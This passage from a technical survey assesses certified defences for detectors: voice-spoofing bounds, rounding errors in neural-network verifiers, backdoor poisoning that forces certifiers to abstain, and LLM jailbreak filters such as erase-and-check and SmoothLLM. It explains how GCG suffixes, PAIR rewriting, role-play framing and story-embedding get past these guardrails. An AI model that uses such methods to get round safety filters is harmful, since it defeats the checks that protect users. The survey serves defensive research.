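The theorem gives no figure for any particular detector, because that would require knowing W, which Saberi and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. They tested the trend by training detectors of face-swap images with increasing amounts of noise. The more noise a detector tolerated, the lower its AUC. The theorem also assumes random noise, so it does not cover changes chosen by an attacker. An attacker can usually flip a verdict with a much smaller change than random noise would need.

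### A bound on errors in voice detection

Banks and other services that recognise customers by voice need to detect synthetic speech. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) proposes PV-VASM, a method that puts an upper bound on the probability that such a detector makes a mistake. The method treats the detector as a black box, so it works with any design.

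Take a genuine recording that someone plays with random amounts of background noise. Let Z be the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the altered recording is genuine. The detector fails when Z is below 0.5. PV-VASM draws thousands of random alterations and averages

exp(s(0.5 − Z))

over them, for some positive number s. Each failure contributes at least 1 to this average, and every other case contributes a small positive amount. With s = 10, for example, a confidence of 0.9 contributes about 0.02 and a confidence of 0.3 about 7.4. The true average therefore cannot be lower than the failure rate.

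A sample's average might be too low by chance. To guard against this, PV-VASM splits the draws into batches, takes the highest batch average and divides it by a safety factor, often 0.9. Another formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the result is still too low. That formula depends on how much the values vary, which the method estimates from the same sample. Kushnir and colleagues note that their estimate is unsuitable when the variation is very large.

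The method was applied to a common type of detector and 300 recordings. For volume changes of up to 10 decibels, the detector classified 98.7% of recordings correctly with a failure bound below 1%. The share was 61% for pitch changes of up to six semitones, at most 39% for background noise and 9% for room echo.

For synthetic speech, the method draws random texts and voices from a speech generator and bounds the probability that the detector accepts the resulting speech as genuine. The second column shows results for the detector after further training on a tenth of the samples from that generator.

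| Speech generator | Bound before extra training | Bound after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| F5 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |

The true error rates may be much lower. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a high bound can result from either a weak detector or a loose calculation, and that it is hard to tell which.

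The larger limitation is that the method assumes random draws. An attacker can generate many recordings and send the most convincing one, or alter a recording until the detector accepts it. If the true error rate were 6.9% and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The paper presents the method as suitable for unseen generators, meaning those missing from the detector's training data. PV-VASM still has to draw samples from a generator to compute a bound for it, so a bound for one generator provides no guarantee for another.

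### Certifying that a picture is real

Hashmi and colleagues respond to the failure of the twenty detectors with a system that tests whether any known generator could have made an image, rather than whether the image is fake. It works backwards from the image to an input that should make a generator produce it, runs the generator on that input, and compares the result with the image. A close match gives a low authenticity score. If the score reaches the threshold for every generator in a chosen set, the system certifies the image as authentic. Otherwise it abstains and shows the reconstruction as evidence that someone could have generated the image.

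The defender calibrates each threshold by scoring a collection of generated images and choosing a value that at most 1% of them would pass. The defender then sets a stricter "security" threshold using the same images after an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to raise the score. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold rose only from 0.0365 to 0.038, although changes of the same size had defeated all twenty ordinary detectors.

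Unlike the certificates in the preceding sections, these have no proof that covers every change of up to 8/255. The 1% figure is how often one particular attack succeeded on one set of images, so it is closer to estimated robust accuracy than to verified robust accuracy. The paper says that a stronger search or a different kind of attack may exceed the threshold, and that the bound does not cover arbitrary transformations. It gives merged images, spliced regions, screenshots and AI-assisted editing as examples of changes that nobody can list in advance. Such edits may add structures that the generators cannot reproduce, which would make a fake look authentic. The defender can recalibrate after discovering a new attack, but this affects only later verdicts.

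The small rise in the threshold may also reflect a weak attack. The attack uses a simplified, differentiable version of the reconstruction process to guide its changes. Athalye and colleagues broke several image defences that had seemed robust only because attacks were following misleading gradients. An independent team would have to try other attacks to see whether that is happening here.

The bound is also an average over generated images. With one generator in the set, the ordinary threshold is set so that about one calibration image in a hundred passes, so an attacker who made 100 unrelated images would have about a 63% chance that at least one passed. Hashmi and colleagues tested an attacker who generated 100 images and altered the best of them. Its score rose from 0.0148 to 0.0154, far below either threshold. But all 100 images came from one prompt, and images of the same subject are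 likely to be about equally easy to reconstruct. The test is therefore more relevant to an attacker who needs a fake of one particular scene than to one who can choose the scene. Requiring an image to pass for several generators makes either kind of attack harder.

Generated images stayed below the ordinary threshold after 23 of 24 common edits, such as cropping, added text and compression. The exception was strong random noise, which raised the score to 0.0366, just above that threshold but below the security threshold. If this score is an average over many images, some of the noisy fakes must have scored higher, possibly above 0.038.

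The system can certify only a small and shrinking share of images. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, 1,116 passed the threshold calibrated for a generator from 2022, while only 55 to 79 passed the thresholds for four setups based on 2024 generators. The team reconstructed every picture with Stable Diffusion 3 alone and applied all five thresholds to those scores, so the counts differ only because of the thresholds. The abstract, however, describes the pictures that passed as images that the generators could not reproduce. Nobody had checked which of the pictures were real.

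Testing an image against one generator takes 11.67 seconds, which suits a newsroom or a court better than a social network. A certificate lists the generators tested and the date, and the defender is supposed to withdraw it if a newer generator can reproduce the image. It cannot account for private generators, because the defender cannot run them.

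## Certificates undone by rounding error or forced abstention

Most attacks in the preceding sections changed an input by more than the proof allowed. A certified system can also fail when the attacker stays within that limit, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong verdict may instead make the system abstain, which leaves the input to whatever fallback the operator has set up.

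### How the order of a sum changes its result

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it can represent only every second whole number. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the consequence with a sum of three terms:

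(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In the first version, the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds the number to 2⁵³ and loses the 1. The same thing happens at 2²⁴ in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the rounding error depends on the order of addition. That order varies with the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Rounding can therefore invalidate a certificate if it occurs in the certifier's calculation or in the network when it classifies an input.

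### Certified radii that are slightly too large

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied rounding errors in the certifier's calculation. A linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b has an exact certified radius of |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If rounding makes the computed radius a little larger than the true one, the certified region includes some inputs just across the decision boundary. Jin and colleagues searched for such inputs, assuming an attacker who knows the classifier and the certifier but cannot alter either.

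The attacker's change also has a size that someone must compute, and rounding can make it look smaller than it is. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways:

| Classifier and certificate | Success, size computed with ordinary rounding | Success, true size within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear digit classifiers, exact formula (highest of 45) | 23.24% | 0.16% |
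| Very small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ordinary digit network, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |

All these rates should be zero. The last column is the stricter test, because a change that actually exceeds the radius does not break the certificate. The steep drop for linear classifiers suggests that many of the successes against networks would also disappear under this stricter test. The network rates also come from an unusually demanding setup, in which Jin and colleagues first found a misclassified image and then ran the verifier at exactly that image's distance from the original. The rates therefore do not measure how often a verifier errs at a radius chosen in advance. Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, although its stated chance of error was 0.1%.

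The excess is usually tiny. For one digit image, it appeared in the thirteenth decimal place. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a sound fix, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. In a linear classifier with very large feature values, the error reached about 1,000.

Jin and colleagues instead recommend rounded interval arithmetic. The certifier replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. This makes the radius slightly smaller and requires extra computation. On the random linear classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0% by both counts. Jin and colleagues did not test it on neural networks.

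### Verified networks that behave differently when they run

Exact arithmetic in the certifier does not help if the network itself rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that had passed MIPVerify, a verifier designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. The attacker could not change the networks, only choose the images. They adjusted the brightness of test images until the verifier could only just prove them robust, then looked for permitted changes to those images where rounding changed the network's classification.

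The attacks succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, where each case was one image on one of five implementations of the same network. The implementation that used a fast convolution method, known to round less accurately, accounted for 32 successes, while the other four had between 8 and 18 each.

The same attack failed against CROWN, a verifier that overestimates the range of possible outputs, much as interval bound propagation does. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones, so the attack produced no false certificates. Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from CROWN only by designing the network themselves, and then they succeeded on all five implementations.

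Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the network can plant extra components in a digit classifier that respond to the precision or order of the machine's arithmetic and switch the network to wrong answers. With identical weights, the network's accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. On a graphics processor, one such network had 0.11% accuracy when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them ten at a time.

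They then ran eight verifiers on four kinds of planted network. A verifier that covered every possible execution would have certified none of the test images.

| Verifiers | Triggered by precision | Triggered by order, easy | Triggered by order, harder | Triggered by order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | detected | detected | missed |

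The precision tests show that a certificate for one precision does not carry over to another, because the network misbehaved at a different precision from the one the verifier used. The hardest network misbehaved in none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, because operators can rarely list every order in which a complex system might add numbers.

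Several of these verifiers already allow for rounding, but the three-term sum shows why that is not enough. Interval arithmetic that follows the order (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives a range from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a machine gets by adding in the other order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable if the verifier follows the same fixed order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, they suspect that finding the most extreme result is computationally intractable. The practical remedy is to certify a network for one deterministic environment, which the operator must then keep unchanged.

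As another solution, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to coarse steps so that every implementation rounds to the same result. They note that researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks.

### Noise that carries a trace of the original

Randomized smoothing works only if noisy copies of two nearby images are hard to tell apart. But when a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the rounded result can contain information about the original value. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built classifiers that use this information. One received a certified radius of 1.26 around a point, although an input about 0.8 away had the other label. Another had certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, although each image had a misclassified neighbour within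 a distance of 1.

These classifiers were purpose-built. On ordinary smoothed classifiers, Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the standard certificates and sound ones. They are concerned about a dishonest vendor who knows the test images and wants to pass an official robustness check.

The repair draws noisy pixel values from a list of whole brightness steps, using random integers, which avoids rounded addition. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds without the repair, 9.87 seconds with it when all images shared one set of noise samples, and 31.70 seconds with it when each image had fresh noise. Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid, but chance errors on different images are no longer independent.

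### Certifiers with machine-checked proofs

Certifiers, like other programs, can also have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined an existing certifier based on the Lipschitz bounds described earlier. This certifier certifies an input when the leading score's margin over every other score exceeds L × ε, where L is the bound for that pair of scores and ε is the radius.

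One bug made the program underestimate L for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier, and the program then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found misclassified inputs within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. This attack requires control of the weights. Because of a second bug, the program issued a certificate of any requested size whenever all the class scores were exactly equal. An attacker who knew the network could search for such an input without controlling the weights.

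Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof of the code's correctness. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds, which is done once per network, took 17 minutes for a digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. Verified robust accuracy on the digits was only 0.01 percentage points below the old program's figure. The method handles only a simple kind of network, and the CIFAR-10 model classified just 57.7% of unaltered images correctly.

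The proof still assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that rounding error can make a Lipschitz certificate false despite its conservative bound. For normally trained networks in single precision, the false certificates Murray found had radii of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found none at the radii used in practice.

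The results changed when Murray altered the weights so that the changes cancelled in exact arithmetic but greatly magnified rounding errors. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 images at its usual radius of 0.3. Murray disproved 24 of those certificates, as well as 204 and 370 for two other image collections, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums because the search could miss other false certificates.

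Rounding error offers little to an attacker who can only submit files to a detector. It gives them slightly more room at the edge of the certified set, and they could usually do better by making changes outside that set. The danger is much greater when the operator buys or downloads a network from a supplier and relies on its certificates as evidence that it is safe. Unlike the embedding-layer flaw in non-negative MalConv, this problem is not visible in the network's design on paper.

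Murray's repair adds a term to the check:

margin > L × ε + E,

where E is a proved limit on how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere in the certified set. Suppose L × ε is 0.30 and E is 0.02. A margin of 0.31 passes the old check and fails the new one. Running the network in higher precision before release can supply measurements that make E smaller. The table shows what this costs in verified robust accuracy:

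| Test data | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

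The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large relative to the certified radius. The method's one-off calculation for CIFAR-10 took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds. GPUPoly, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, did well on MNIST in single precision but verified at most 0.02% of images in the other four collections.

A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory but not the Python program that applies it. The theory assumes standard rounding, so it does not cover some of the specialised routines that make modern processors fast. The method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision.

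It also certifies nothing for the tampered networks at their usual radii. Refusing is the right response there, but somebody still has to deal with the refused input.

### Forcing a certified system to abstain

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that return a verdict only with a certificate and otherwise use a fallback, such as a simpler model, a person or a refusal to act. Their attacker tampers with training so that the network loses its certificates on any input carrying a chosen mark. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so tests before release show nothing unusual.

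They considered two attackers. One trains the network and supplies it to the victim. The other can only slip extra examples into the victim's training data. In the main experiments these amounted to 1% of the data and kept the network from learning a stable answer for marked images. The mark was a small white square in a corner of the picture. These are the shares of digit images certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 after the second kind of attack:

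| Victim's training method | Marked images, no attack | Marked images, after attack | Unmarked images, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3% | 15.6% | 86.6% |
| On attack examples | 92.3% | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| With certified bounds | 97.2% | 33.8% | 97.2% |

The share of traffic-sign photographs certified at a radius of 0.005 fell from 83.0% to 40.8% for a network trained with certified bounds. A different certifier gave similar results on the digits. The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to poisoning 1% of the data, but in its tables that drop occurs only when the attacker trains the network. The largest drop in the tables from poisoned data alone was 77 points. In the 95-point case, the network still labelled 98.6% of marked images correctly, so even testing its accuracy on marked images would not have revealed the tampering.

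Training with certified bounds for a larger radius preserved most certificates despite the poisoning, but many of them must have been for wrong labels. At a radius of 0.05, the network still had certificates for 93.6% of marked images, while accuracy on those images averaged only 8.8% across the five networks trained this way. In a detector, such certificates could be worse than abstention, because the operator would receive a certified mistake instead of a warning.

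Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against tampered networks. Two detected nothing, probably because they look for a mark that pushes inputs towards one label, and this attack has no target label. The third, which removes rarely active neurons, raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0% at its strongest setting, compared with 90.8% for unmarked images.

### When the fallback is a human reviewer

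Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost of handling an input as

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. A network takes milliseconds per input and a person takes at least seconds, so a small rise in a can dominate the total. Their example is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. An attacker might put the mark in a software library that many developers use, and then ordinary updates would fill the queue.

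The digit results give a sense of scale, though nobody has run this attack on a malware detector with reviewers. With certified training, the abstention rate on marked images rose from 2.8% to 66.2%. At those rates, if a store received 10,000 marked submissions a day and each review took five minutes, the reviewers' daily work would rise from about 23 hours to about 550.

A team that cannot review every submission in time has to delay some, reject them unread or let them through. Delaying or rejecting them stops legitimate software from reaching users. Letting them through means an attack on availability can also get malware past the detector, even if every certificate holds.

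As their first remedy, Lorenz and colleagues propose a fallback large enough to handle every input. If humans are the fallback, this would give up most of the savings that justified an automatic detector. They also call for a proven limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain, and for guarantees against tampering with training data, but they supply neither. Protecting the training data alone would not prevent forced abstention, since GhostCert made one smoothed classifier abstain on up to 84% of images by altering only the images.

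## Certified filters for language-model prompts and outputs

Companies that offer language models often add a guardrail, a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs for forbidden content. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a forbidden answer anyway. One guardrail, erase-and-check, has a short and correct proof that adding a limited amount of text to a harmful request cannot hide it. Later guarantees depend on how random changes affect an attack, or cover only the last layer of a filter. None of these guarantees covers thorough rewording, which is also the main gap in certificates for spam filters.

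### Erase-and-check

Many jailbreaks add a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. The best-known method, GCG, uses a model's gradients to choose the string. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defense called erase-and-check, which deletes up to d tokens from the prompt in every way that could undo the attacker's addition. It then runs a safety filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

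Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags on its own, and suppose an attacker appends ℓ tokens, where ℓ is at most d. The proof takes two lines:

1. One of the remainders lacks exactly the last ℓ tokens, so it is P.
2. The filter flags P, and one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt.

The argument holds against an adaptive adversary because it doesn't depend on what the tokens are or how the attacker found them. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, as a filter, and a version of GCG cut its detection rate from 100% to zero with 12 added tokens. With erase-and-check and d = 12, the detection rate cannot fall below the filter's rate on unaltered prompts.

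That rate is also the certified detection rate for any d. It was 92% for a filter built on Llama 2, measured on 520 requests from the public AdvBench collection. For DistilBERT, it was 100% on 120 of those requests. The guarantee is this strong because it covers only the verdict "harmful". Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same remainders could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens.

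A larger d requires more calls to the filter, and the number depends on where the attacker may add text. The last column is for a 16-token request, about the average in AdvBench, with 20 added tokens and d = 20:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter calls for an n-token prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about n × d | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | grows as n to the power d | about 55 billion |

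Allowing two separate blocks roughly squares the number for one block. For scattered tokens, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to cover just six.

Each call also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless versions, independently, a harmless prompt would trigger an alarm about 2% of the time with 21 calls and 41% of the time with 531. Real errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce them. The resulting filter passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when they allowed for one block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, but these prompts averaged only 14 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt would need nearly 20,000 calls even with d = 20, and the tests didn't measure how many false alarms that many calls would cause.

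### Requests outside the proof

The proof applies only to requests that the filter already catches. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the AdvBench requests, and an attacker can send those unchanged. The DistilBERT filter missed none of its 120 test requests, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. Its test requests came from the same collection as its training requests, so it may do worse on requests written in another style.

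Rewording changes the request P, and deleting tokens doesn't restore the original wording, so the filter has to detect the reworded version directly. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

The proof also does not cover additions longer than d tokens. Someone who places a request in the middle of a long story adds text on both sides, so the operator would need to cover two blocks of perhaps hundreds of tokens each. A verdict of "safe" therefore means only that the prompt cannot be produced by adding up to d tokens, in the permitted places, to a request that the filter recognises.

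### SmoothLLM and fragile attack strings

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that GCG's strings often stop working after a few typing errors. It makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge program decides which answers are jailbreaks. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers whose verdict matches the majority.

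The guarantee assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies resist, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The value of α follows from k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the attack string. (The paper's formula for α has a misprint, with the number of changed characters in one place where the length of the attack string belongs. The figures below use the corrected formula.)

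The prompts that Robey and colleagues generated for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the attack string. When SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters (q = 10%) in a prompt of that length, it changes 16, about nine of them in the string. If changing eight characters in the string is enough to defeat the attack (k = 8), each altered copy has a probability α of about 0.78 of defeating it, and ten copies stop the attack with 99% probability. If twelve changes are needed (k = 12), α is about 0.09, and the probability that ten copies stop the attack is below 0.1%.

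The operator chooses q and N, but k depends on the attack. An attacker who finds a string that tolerates more perturbation can therefore make the guarantee worthless, even though the theorem remains true. Randomized smoothing for images assumes a limit on the size of the attacker's change but nothing about how that change behaves. Robey and colleagues call their assumption about k "simplifying". They also assume a judge that recognises every jailbreak, although a real judge is itself a detector that can make mistakes.

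In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on one model and 51% on another to below 1% on both. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, on two of the models tested. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised nonsense strings against a simplified version of SmoothLLM. This attack was no stronger than ordinary GCG, but the result doesn't show whether an attacker could do better with fluent text. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown with image classifiers that designers' own adaptive tests often miss a defence's weaknesses.

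### Revised assumptions about fragility

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. As they changed more characters in an attack string, its success rate fell quickly and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Changing six characters lowers the rate to about 4.4%, but this curve never falls below 1.3%, however many characters are changed. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute to PAIR's reliance on meaning instead of exact characters.

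They replaced the old assumption with a weaker one: once at least k characters of the string have changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that at least k characters of the string change).

In the paper's example, k is 6, ε is 5%, and 24 characters change in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string. The formula then gives an α of about 0.93 or more, and ten copies stop the attack with more than 99.9% probability.

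The estimate of ε is the weak point, because the definition applies to each attack string separately but Kumarappan and Mehrotra average over many strings. An average of 5% could mean that every string survives 5% of the time, in which case voting would stop nearly all of them, or that one string in twenty survives every time, in which case voting would not stop that string. An adaptive adversary would look for such strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the defence, and they warn that the fitted values may not carry over to other models or attacks.

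Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, state their theorem without k. Their system disrupts each copy and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, before the model answers. The theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − ε (here the permitted failure rate of the whole vote) if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

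Under the bound, 95% success requires α to be at least 0.89 with ten copies or 0.62 with a hundred. An exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough with ten copies, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that voting turns a clear majority into near-certainty, not that α is high enough for any particular attack. For that, Lin and colleagues assume that refusals increase at least in proportion to the disruption, at a rate L that they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast refusals can change, so it can't guarantee that they increase at all. If a fluent request means the same after disruption and repair, the model may be just as likely to answer it.

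### A certificate for changed tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a certificate that holds against any attack that changes at most R tokens of the user's message. The system makes several copies of the message and hides all but a random selection of its tokens in each. A specially trained language model decides whether to refuse each copy, and the system takes a vote over those decisions.

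The condition printed for R is too lenient. Let c be the share of possible copies that contain none of the changed tokens. The attacker may be able to flip the vote of every other copy, so a verdict with vote share pA is certain to stand only if

pA − (1 − c) > 1/2.

The paper's condition, which also appears in its algorithm, amounts to pA > 1 − c when there are two possible verdicts. For a 100-token message where each copy keeps ten tokens and the vote share is 99%, this condition gives a radius of 35 tokens, while the sound one gives 6. About 99% of the copies would contain at least one token changed by an attacker who altered 35, so the attacker could control almost the whole vote.

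Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The error in the formula doesn't affect that measurement, but the measurement covers only the attacks they tried and isn't a guarantee. A sound radius of six tokens would be about as small as the radii certified for spam filters, and rewording a request can easily change more than six tokens.

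### Tests with fluent jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran SmoothLLM and erase-and-check against 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. The prompts used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, averaged about 400 tokens, and were not adapted to either defence. The table shows the share that produced a jailbreak on each of six models that anyone can download:

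| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

Neither defence made much difference on average, and the choice of model mattered far more. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, citing the rise from 24% to 38% for Phi-4. They suggest that the random typing errors disturbed the wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse.

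The erase-and-check results cast doubt on how much such changes show. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it cannot make a model answer a prompt it would have refused. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0% to 11% must therefore have another cause, such as randomness in the model's answers or errors by the program that judged them. The same cause could explain part of Phi-4's rise.

The test may not have followed the published erase-and-check rule either, which blocks a prompt if any shortened version is labelled unsafe. Pratap and colleagues count 91 cases as missed jailbreaks although every shortened version was labelled unsafe. They also found the same success rate whether they erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which they attribute to harmful intent being spread through the whole text. This explanation is plausible and follows from the proof that a fluent request with no removable addition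 gets no extra protection. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often erase-and-check fails on such requests.

### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail

All these methods wrap a procedure around a filter or model and treat its inner workings as unknown. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead examined the inside of the filter. A guardrail classifier of the kind they studied first turns a text into a long list of numbers, x, called its representation. The last layer computes

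score = σ(w·x + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

Kezins and colleagues defined harm by example, drawing a hyperrectangle (a box in many dimensions) around the representations of 10,000 toxic exchanges. They rotated the box to match the directions in which the points spread out, so that it fit more closely. They then calculated the exact lowest score anywhere in the box, which lies at one corner, using the same method that interval bound propagation uses for a single neuron.

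If the lowest score exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every text whose representation lies in the box. Otherwise the box contains a "safety hole", a point that the classifier would not flag. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and found holes in all of them. Dividing the toxic examples into clusters, each with its own box, did not change the result.

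Their other method fits one or more Gaussian clouds to the same points, a model called a Gaussian mixture. The weighted sum turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of values, so a formula gives the share of the modelled harm that scores above the threshold. The table compares that share with the results of simply running each classifier on toxic texts:

| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 examples | Flagged among 100 toxic test texts | Flagged according to the Gaussian model |
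|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues call the last column certified coverage, but it is not a lower bound on detection. Llama's classifier flagged 100 out of 100 such texts, which would almost never happen if it really missed 20% of them. More likely, the clouds fit the data badly. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its modelled coverage to 100%, but the classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

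### Points that no text may reach

A safety hole is a point in representation space that may not correspond to any text. In an invented two-dimensional example, let the score be σ(3x₁ − 2x₂) and the threshold 0.5. Two toxic texts have representations (0.4, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.9), with scores of 0.73 and 0.77, so the classifier flags both. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (0.4, 0.9), which scores 0.35. The verifier reports a hole there even if no text has a representation near that corner.

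Real boxes have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and far more empty corners. A box contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so nearly all of the points don't correspond to any such text. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot convert a hole back into text. The evasive feature lists in the PDF study raised the same problem, but Chen and colleagues could rebuild the files and test them.

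Kezins and colleagues answer that the holes reflect real mistakes, because some of the 10,000 toxic examples scored below the thresholds. This is good evidence that the classifiers miss some toxic texts, but running them on the examples would have shown that without any verification. The low scores also mean that a single box around all the examples had to fail, regardless of how the classifier scored the parts of the box that contained no examples. The result for the smaller boxes is harder to interpret, because the clustering method can leave unusual examples outside every box.

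Passing the check would be more informative than failing it, since a proof about every point in a box covers every point there that a text can reach. But the proof would protect only texts whose representations fall inside the box. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic examples contained just 23% of 100 new ones, none of them written to evade detection. An attacker would try to move a harmful text's representation outside the box, and the proof doesn't limit how far rewording can move it. Kezins and colleagues verify only the last layer and leave the rest of the network as an open problem.

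### Bounds on harmful outputs

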